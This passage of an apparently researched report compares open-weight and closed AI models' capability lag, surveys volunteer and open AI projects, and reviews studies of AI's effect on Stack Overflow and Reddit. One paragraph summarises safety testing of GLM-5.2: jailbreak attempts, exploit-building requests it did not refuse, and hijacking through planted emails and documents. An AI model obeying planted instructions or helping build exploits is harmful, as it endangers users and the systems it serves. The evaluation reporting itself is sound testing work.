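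Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by October. It scored 160 on Epoch's Cyber ECI, a version of its index for cyber skills, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That places it between GPT-5.4, a closed model from March that scored 157, and two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on this comparison. The closed leaders had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests, and about fifteen benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered for an early version of the index mostly measured the ability to build exploits.

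The October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The lag may have widened again after the closed models' jump in April, or open-weight models may trail by more on Epoch's tests than on AISI's. Either way, AISI's finding of a narrower gap is weak evidence of a lasting trend. A model that trails by half a year can still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

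### Published and unpublished tests

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 more broadly. It concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capability to that of Opus 4.6, from February. That makes the lag about six months overall and four months in cyber. The scores, in per cent, differ greatly from one test to another:

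| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
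| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench is the only test in the table that CAISI has not published. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, the published coding test, but 36 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

One explanation is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include test questions or their answers. Developers can also tune a model to do well on published tests without using the questions themselves. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune for published tests more aggressively than makers of closed ones. If so, indexes made mostly of published tests understate the lag.

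Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because GLM-5.2 also trails badly on the two cyber tests, which are public. Those tests are hard, while the mathematics test is so easy for current models that all four scores are close to the maximum. PortBench may separate the models partly because it is hard too.

The evidence on DeepSeek V4 Pro is more informative. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model was about two months behind the leading closed models, but CAISI estimated about eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing where the model did badly. Each 400-point increase on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of completing a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task were about 14 times as high.

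Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. The experiment is too small to estimate the lag in months, but its results are consistent with PortBench's.

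CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks without openly malicious wording, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It resisted attempts to hijack it through planted emails and documents better than other open-weight models, though not as well as American closed ones. These results apply to the model as Z.ai released it, but anyone running it on their own hardware can remove its refusals.

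### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models differ widely. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Z.ai's comparison with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 implies a lag of at most two months. The table lists these figures beside the official ones.

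| Basis of the estimate | GLM-5.2, months behind | DeepSeek V4 Pro, months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | 2 at most (coding) | about 2 |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 | no estimate |
| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 | 5 |
| Combined cyber tests (CAISI) | 4 | no estimate |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | nearly 7 | more than 7 |
| Tests in several fields (CAISI) | 6 | 8 |

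Most of this spread comes from the choice of tests. Both models look best on the results their developers chose to report, and worse on long tasks and on benchmarks that include unpublished tests.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Suppose an open-weight model released on 1 June matches a closed model that was released on 1 January and overtaken by a better closed model on 1 March. AISI and CAISI would count from the older model's release and report a lag of five months. Epoch would count from when that model lost the lead and report three. Both rules are valid, but AISI and CAISI measure how long ago closed models reached that level, while Epoch measures how long ago they surpassed it.

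Some comparisons measure differences in score rather than time. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. That gap between countries is compatible with a lag of several months. Stanford HAI also found that some widely used tests are unreliable, with invalid questions making up 42% of one mathematics benchmark.

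Open-weight models' lag in general capability can reasonably be put at four to six months for early 2026. The most recent figure is Raschka's, which is three months for December. Both figures probably understate the lag on unfamiliar or lengthy work.

### What a lag leaves out

All of these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to outsiders. Its developer has had it for longer and may have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge. Google, for instance, gave selected partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to everyone else on 13 October. Unreleased models matter most when a developer uses them itself, for example to speed up its own research, and outsiders cannot measure that advantage.

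Cyber tests can overstate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in practice. AISI and CAISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers get versions that block some cyber work, so a lower-scoring open-weight model may be more useful to them, for attack or for defence.

The lag also doesn't measure who can run the model. CAISI needed data-centre processors for GLM-5.2, as AMD did for Kimi K3. People with only a home computer have to wait for smaller models, which took up to a year to match the closed leaders when Epoch studied them in August 2025. Renting an open-weight model is cheaper in AISI's price comparison, but that comparison uses expensive closed models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model of similar ability, DeepSeek cost less on five of seven tests, and its cost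 ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Open-weight models may be catching up partly by training on the outputs of closed ones, a practice called distillation. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and Fable's outputs would contain few examples to learn from. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber skills. If distillation explains much of the progress, a short lag is weaker evidence that open-weight developers can match closed models on their own. Closed developers could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their models, and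 distillation alone would be unlikely to put an open-weight model ahead.

Every measured lag depends on companies choosing to publish their models' weights. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, made most of the leading open-weight models in these comparisons, and none of the leading models came from a volunteer project. Raschka's lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93 if American companies alone had published weights. Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models, but Epoch's data list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, but TechInformed reports that the licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

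## What volunteers and open projects have built

Volunteers have trained a few large models, but they do more work on other parts of AI development. They collect text, write tools and tests, compress and adapt the models that companies release, and teach other people to do the same.

### EleutherAI and BLOOM

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. They wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a paid service. The group first assembled the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of text that many other developers later used. Companies then donated the computing power it needed. Google lent the chips for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (another word for weights) released in June 2021. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied 96 graphics processors, or GPUs, for GPT-NeoX-20B, which followed in February 2022. GPT-J did about as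 well as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size, but the full GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

BLOOM, which the BigScience collaboration released in July 2022, was as large as GPT-3. It had 176 billion parameters, and BigScience trained it on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

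6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ operations

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. PaLM's was one of the industry's largest known training runs, and it used no more than seven times as much compute as BLOOM's.

BLOOM was further behind in quality. In HELM, Stanford University's late-2022 comparison of 30 models, it did worse on English tasks than the original GPT-3, which was more than two years old. This was partly because only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was English, and probably also because the researchers lacked practice with models of this size.

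EleutherAI became a nonprofit with paid staff in 2023. Its free software for testing language models is still in wide use.

### Fully open models today

Salaried teams now build the main fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data and code, along with copies of the models saved at many points during training, so researchers can trace when a model picked up a skill or an error. The institute reported in March 2025 that OLMo 2 32B outscored GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests. GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model and was eight months old by then.

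Two researchers started Marin, a larger project, at Stanford in 2024. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the project's biggest model so far, which uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. The plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens and finish the main training on 1 December 2026. Anyone can follow the run live and read the code and logs.

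Early in the run, the team publicly predicted the model's final score on a standard test by extrapolating from runs 300 times smaller. Closed developers make similar forecasts, but outsiders can rarely check them. The project's shared methods have also produced a small model of DNA sequences. Open Athena reports that it rivals a model 40 times its size and took about 1,980 times less computation to train, which suggests that expertise can make up for a lot of hardware in a specialised field like this one.

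Marin has many outside participants, but the nonprofit Open Athena employs all its full-time engineers. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, donated the computing power for the big run, and Google donated the chips for earlier Marin models. EleutherAI also depended on donors for computing power. A project like this can publish everything it learns, but it needs a donor with a great many processors to train a large model.

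### Training over the internet

Some groups try to avoid this dependence by combining many people's computers, but these computers have to exchange a lot of data. In ordinary training, many processors hold copies of the model and work on different text. After every step they exchange corrections, with one number for each parameter. Links inside a data centre can carry this traffic, but home connections are too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way at a typical home upload speed.

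The largest completed run over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how the participants reduced the traffic:

1. Each participant trains a full copy of the model for 30 steps without contacting anyone.
2. The participant's software works out how far each weight has moved, divides these changes into blocks of 4,096, and keeps only the 64 largest in each block.
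3. It rounds each of those changes to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position in the block.
4. It saves whatever it did not send and carries most of that over to the next round, so that small changes add up until they are large enough to send.
5. Every participant downloads the selected messages, averages them and makes the same update.

A block of 4,096 changes at 32 bits each takes 131,072 bits. The compressed version takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which is about 146 times smaller. Participants also sent it only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times less than if they had sent uncompressed changes after every step. They computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results.

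Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model on a small sample of text, to guard against faulty or dishonest work. It accepted up to 20 contributions per round and averaged 16.9. The whole run had at least 70 participants.

Few of the contributors to Covenant-72B can have been hobbyists, because each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent. The project rewarded contributors through a cryptocurrency network, so it is evidence that strangers can train a model together if someone pays them, but weaker evidence that they would do it for free.

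The finished model, Covenant-72B, performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from July 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter that the model was trained on about 160 chips, while the leading models use tens to hundreds of thousands (*ImportAI 449*, 2026).

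This method makes taking part expensive because every participant has to hold the whole model. The company Macrocosmos splits the model instead. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes its test run, in which each machine had a single older GPU and held a sixteenth of a 100-billion-parameter model. Each machine passed its intermediate results to the next, compressing each one from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. The network ran at about 65% of the speed of similar machines in one data centre, and each GPU cost as little as $1.25 an hour.

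However, Macrocosmos rented all 48 GPUs itself, from five American data centres, and stopped after two days to save money. By then the model had been trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. The run tested the network and did not produce a useful model.

The table's figures for these runs use the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for each token. The figure for Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of 2025 used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest internet runs.

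| Model | Training computation (10²³ operations) | Source of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 | French public supercomputer |
| PaLM, closed (2022) | 25 | Google |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 12 | Google Cloud cluster |
| Grok 4, closed (2025) | about 5,000 | xAI |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 | Participants rewarded in cryptocurrency |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 0.007 | Rented by Macrocosmos |
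| Marin 535B (2026, planned) | 25 | Gift from the Huang family's foundation |

Fully open projects now train models with more computation than they used to, but the leading companies have increased theirs much faster. In 2022, PaLM took about six times as much computation to train as BLOOM. Grok 4, which is more than a year old, took about 200 times as much as Marin's largest run and 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

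Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet have grown about 20 times a year since 2020, though from a tiny base, compared with 5 times for leading models. It calculates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak, it could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days, but that is well short of current needs. Training also becomes less efficient as participants are added, and going from one to eight reduces quality as much as using a third less computation.

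Large companies use these methods too. Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, a technique in which machines train for many steps between exchanges. Google DeepMind (2026) has since used a version of it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Progress in training over the internet therefore helps companies link their data centres as well as helping small groups pool their machines.

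### Shrinking and adapting companies' models

Volunteers have had more influence on how people run models. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers, including laptops without a powerful graphics card. It relies on quantisation, which stores a model's weights using fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped home computer. Other volunteers make quantised copies of new models and upload them, so most users don't have to convert models themselves.

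Adapting a model has also become cheaper. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Suppose one layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA can represent a change to the whole grid as the product of two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original number. People can train these weights on modest hardware and share them as a small file. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people made such add-ons for particular artistic styles.

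Pooling home computers to run a model is easier than pooling them to train one. BigScience's *Petals* lets each user load part of a large model and connect to others who hold the remaining parts. It produces up to six tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is fast enough for a chat but slow for the long tasks people now give to AI agents.

### Who makes the models people download

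The broadest evidence on the balance between volunteers and companies comes from Hugging Face's records. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, and paid annotators to classify the models that ranked among the 200 most popular in any week.

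| Type of developer | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69% | 37% |
| Individuals without an affiliation | 17% | 39% |
| Online communities | 0% | 10% |
| Universities | 10% | 9% |
| Nonprofits | 5% | 5% |

Many of the models that individuals and communities upload are adapted versions of companies' models, so volunteers' apparent lead over companies partly reflects the companies' own work. Someone who downloads a quantised copy of DeepSeek-R1 from a volunteer's page is using a model that DeepSeek paid to train. The study credits the original developer in some analyses and the uploader in others. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The largest of the three is named after LM Studio, a company's app for running models at home.

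Models downloaded in 2025 averaged about 20 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million. Many popular downloads are small tools that classify text or recognise objects in pictures, and individuals can still compete in building these. The download figures are therefore good evidence that volunteers distribute and adapt models on a large scale, but they provide little evidence of who can build a strong one.

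Models from universities and nonprofits accounted for about 14% of downloads, well below the academic share of the models in Blankvoort's index. Longpre and colleagues also found that downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14%.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a download for an experiment abandoned within the hour counts the same as one that serves a company's customers for a year.

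### Courses, tutorials and the NanoGPT speedrun

Much of the knowledge needed for this work is free. The organisation fast.ai has published practical courses on neural networks since 2016, and Hugging Face has a course on using language models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has recorded lectures in which he builds a small GPT model line by line. This kind of material has stayed available even as participation in question-and-answer sites has fallen. Its effect is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many learners would have learned the subject without it, and some of them go on to work for the leading developers.

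The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that grew out of Karpathy's teaching code, provides a clearer record of what happens when people build on each other's published work. Entrants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Each record-holder publishes the full code, and the next entrant starts from it.

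*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the times up to autumn 2025. The latest time in the table comes from a post by Wang (2026).

| Date | Training time | Speed-up since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (starting point) | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 times |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.3 times |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 1.7 times |
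| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 1.05 times |

The contest has made training about 35 times faster on the same type of hardware. Entrants made most of that gain in the first year, partly by combining techniques that were already published. Later improvements were harder to find, and many appeared only in the contest's shared code.

The May 2026 record came from three Yale students taking a course on AI infrastructure, as djdumpling recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). They started from code that incorporated about 80 earlier records, and they took ideas from recent papers, an OpenAI contest, and conversations with Claude and GPT models. Most of their experiments failed, and the one that worked adapted a published technique called exclusive self-attention.

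Attention is the part of a language model that gathers information from other tokens in the text. Its output y for a given token also contains some information that the model already has about that token, in the direction of a vector v. The technique removes this redundant part. The students first removed all of it in three layers, and the model narrowly missed the target. They then let training choose how much to remove:

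y ← y − tanh(α) × (the part of y that points along v)

Each attention head, one of the units that compute attention in a layer, has its own adjustable number α. It starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before the change. With 36 α values across six layers, the model learned slightly faster and could reach the target in 1,410 scheduled steps instead of 1,440. This saved 0.6 seconds and took about 15 lines of code. The students also published their failed attempts, so later entrants need not repeat them.

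Taking part in the contest is cheap. Eight H100s cost about $24 an hour, according to figures Willison (2026) quotes from Karpathy, so an 81-second run costs roughly 54 cents, not counting preparation. The starting version would have cost $18 a run. Many people can afford to test ideas at this scale, and the contest comes close to Benkler's conditions for peer production because the tasks are small and separate, and participants can settle most arguments about whether a contribution works with a stopwatch and a test score.

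Karpathy used many of the contest's improvements in nanochat, a free project for training a small chatbot from scratch. In January 2026 he could train a model that beat the full-size GPT-2's score for about $73, while he estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Better chips account for part of the difference. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. Entrants have cut the training time from 74 minutes to less than one.

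Large developers can use all of this too. Moonshot used Muon, a method for adjusting weights that the machine learning researcher Keller Jordan introduced in the speedrun, to train Kimi K2, and Jordan later joined OpenAI. Like any published method, Muon narrows the gap between the leading companies and everyone else only if those companies already had an equivalent.

Some lessons from the speedrun may not carry over to large models. djdumpling found that several methods failed because they need more than about 1,500 steps to become useful. Leading models train for far longer, so they may benefit from methods that fail in the speedrun and get no benefit from some that succeed there.

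AI systems have started to take over the search for improvements. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect had Claude and GPT models work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The models made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $42,000 at Karpathy's price for slightly older chips. Wang also credits the June record to an AI-driven effort. If this continues, access to computing power will matter more, even in a contest that suits volunteers.

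### Economic value and actual use

Open-source software is worth far more than it cost to write. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that recreating the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, while having every company write its own version of the packages it uses would cost $8.8 trillion. The second figure probably overstates what would be lost without open source, since companies would buy shared commercial products instead of each writing everything themselves. The study covers software in general, not AI models. It also measures benefits to everyone, including the largest technology companies, so it does not show whether free software weakens them.

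The same study found that 5% of the developers created 96% of the larger value. A commons can therefore depend on a few people, who may need steady pay. Smith and colleagues give the example of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with over 3.5 billion downloads, whose core team has received money from the French government.

Free models have not displaced closed ones to the same extent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The study used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source for their own work because its users and selection of models are not typical. Its data also excludes people who run models on their own machines.

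Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, gives more recent figures in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, a defence of open models published in July 2026. Krikorian (2026) says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the money. Mozilla's estimate and Nagle and Yue's may not measure the same thing, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that open models' share is growing.

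Open models earn a small share of revenue because their prices are low, so the share is less discouraging than it looks. Customers pay nearly five times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones by Nagle and Yue's figures, and about 12 times as much by Mozilla's. If a customer moves to an open model at a tenth of the price, the closed developer loses all the revenue from that use and the open model's host gains little.

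Most usage stays with closed models even though open ones are much cheaper. Quality is one reason, since the best closed models remain some months ahead and a mistake in important work can cost more than the model does. Switching also takes effort, because a company has to test the new model and either find a host it trusts or run the model itself. Krikorian argues that the greatest obstacle is increasingly the harness, the software around the model that controls the model's memory. A customer whose records and working habits are tied to one company's harness may stay even when an equally good model is free. Krikorian advises developers to store this material in portable formats and keep a second model ready.

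## Studies of how AI affects public knowledge-sharing

Much of language models' programming ability comes from training on answers that volunteers wrote for each other. Many of those answers came from Stack Overflow, a free question-and-answer site that opened in 2008. Many programmers now ask a model instead. If volunteers stop writing public answers as a result, newcomers and small developers lose a resource they could use on the same terms as the largest companies.

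### Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT

Posting on Stack Overflow was already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) therefore compared the site with four others that ChatGPT was less likely to replace. They chose Stack Overflow's Russian version and Segmentfault, a similar Chinese site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They added two mathematics sites because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

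The researchers counted questions and answers each week from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted this equation:

log(posts) = site + week + β × treated

The site term allows for lasting differences in size, and the week term allows for events that affect every site, such as holidays. "Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other sites. The estimate of β was −0.163, which means Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts on average than the comparison with the other sites would predict (e^−0.163 ≈ 0.85). The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. In raw numbers, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate of decline.

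The estimated fall in questions alone was 10%, with weaker statistical support. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a larger fall, averaging 14% and reaching 28% by May 2023.

Losing only beginners' routine questions would not matter much, but experienced users also posted less:

| Author's earlier posts | Weekly posts before ChatGPT | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | −8% |
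| 1 to 10 | almost 20,000 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | about 17,500 | −22% |
| More than 100 | 16,000 | −15% |

In the two most experienced groups, answers fell more than questions. Post quality, as measured by readers' votes, did not change, but votes are a crude measure and would not show whether questions had become harder.

Posts on Stack Overflow fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript. Across 69 languages, those with more public code, and so more material for training ChatGPT, tended to lose more posts. This is good evidence that people had switched to ChatGPT, because a general loss of interest in the site would probably not vary with the amount of training data for each language.

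The researchers could not see what people typed into ChatGPT, and another event that affected only Stack Overflow in those months could have had a similar effect. They consider 25% a minimum, because some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions and ChatGPT probably drew some posts away from the comparison sites too. They did not extend the comparison beyond May 2023. Later models were better at mathematics, and some were available in Russia and China, so the comparison sites were no longer a guide to what would have happened without AI. The study is strong evidence about one site over six months, but it cannot be used to separate the causes of the much larger fall since then.

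### Reddit and the questions that remained

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared posting up to March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics fell markedly, but there was no detectable decline in matching communities on Reddit, a discussion site where programmers also ask for help. The study also estimated that Stack Overflow had lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic.

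Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to social ties, because Reddit's developer communities are more sociable than Stack Overflow, which exists purely to exchange information. This is plausible, but they did not measure those ties. People also post news, opinions and career worries on Reddit, and ChatGPT is a poor substitute for human readers of such posts.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) supports the finding with a better comparison. It compares 26 information-seeking communities with 90 hobby communities of similar size over the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The results rule out a fall in posting of more than 3.4% in the information-seeking communities. Machine-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones, but their share rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more than in the hobby communities. A difference of 5.1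 points would have been needed to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

The researchers also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Reddit communities were already drifting apart then, at rates similar to the effects that other studies attribute to AI. This is a problem for comparisons with the previous year, such as Burtch and colleagues' analysis of posts. It matters less for del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared sites over the same weeks and found that their result held after they allowed for different trends. Still, the Reddit results are a reason not to treat Stack Overflow as typical, at least in the first few months after ChatGPT's release.

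The two 2024 studies also differ on who left Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of questioners' accounts rose, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell least among first-time posters. One possible reason is that they compared newcomers with those on other sites, whose numbers may also have fallen.

The questions people still asked on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch were more unusual. Neha Sharma and Simin Li analysed 9.3 million questions posted there from 2018 to 2023, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. They called a question novel if its combination of topic tags had never appeared before. Seven months after the launch, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share since at least 2020.

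Most of that increase came from a decline in familiar questions, which fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. These figures imply about 80,000 familiar and 43,000 novel questions a month beforehand, so 35% were novel. The loss of familiar questions alone would have raised that share to 38%, and the extra novel ones brought it to 39% on average. A new combination of tags is also only a rough sign of a new problem, since someone can ask a simple question about two tools that people rarely use together.

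### Question counts up to autumn 2026

Reports of Stack Overflow's decline in 2026 give very different monthly question counts. The lowest, about 300, comes from *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026), which the technology news site Slashdot posted on 5 January, so it may cover only the first few days of that month. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives a full January total of 2,910, using the public database of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

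Monthly questions on Stack Overflow have fallen further since. In late October, KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) used the same database to count 969 questions for September, compared with 109,120 in November 2022 and about 207,000 in March 2014, the busiest month. October had 808 questions by the 24th, when the data ended, and was on course for about 1,040.

The monthly figures change depending on when someone runs the query. July 2026 had 1,442 questions in an August count and 1,175 in an October one. The database leaves out deleted questions, which can explain that drop but not the rise in December 2025's figure from 3,314 to 4,166 between the same two counts. Every count for a month in 2026 is still below 1.5% of the peak.

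PPC Land's annual totals put the early effect of ChatGPT in perspective:

| Period | New questions | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −39% over six years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | Incomplete year |

Some of the decline has nothing to do with AI. Stack Overflow's moderators became quicker to close duplicate and low-quality questions in 2014, as a former contributor recalls in *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*. Newcomers often found the site hostile, as one of its executives admitted in 2018. Programmers began moving to Discord and Telegram chat groups around 2020, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, also cites the moderators' strike of 2023 and later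 policy changes, and concludes that AI alone cannot explain the fall after 2022.

These causes probably don't explain most of the decline, though. Questions fell by about 15% a year from 2020 to 2022, faster than over the previous few years. If that rate had continued, Stack Overflow would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025, seven and a half times the actual number. AI is the most likely reason for much of the difference. A feedback loop may have added to its effect, as fewer visitors meant fewer answers, which gave people less reason to ask.

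The recent counts also weaken Sharma's conclusion that people still need each other for problems nobody has solved before. Even if every question in September 2026 was novel, the total would be about 2% of the monthly number of novel questions in the period after ChatGPT's launch, so people now take most of their unusual problems elsewhere too.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that people now reach its knowledge in other ways, such as through AI assistants trained on it. The archive of about 24 million questions is still available, and question counts do not measure how many people read it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents visited less often for simple questions, and 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers. An archive remains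 useful for old software, but it does not cover tools created after it was written.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost editors is weak. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with those that do not. The similar articles received relatively fewer views after ChatGPT's launch. They may also have received fewer edits, particularly if new, but that result was inconclusive.

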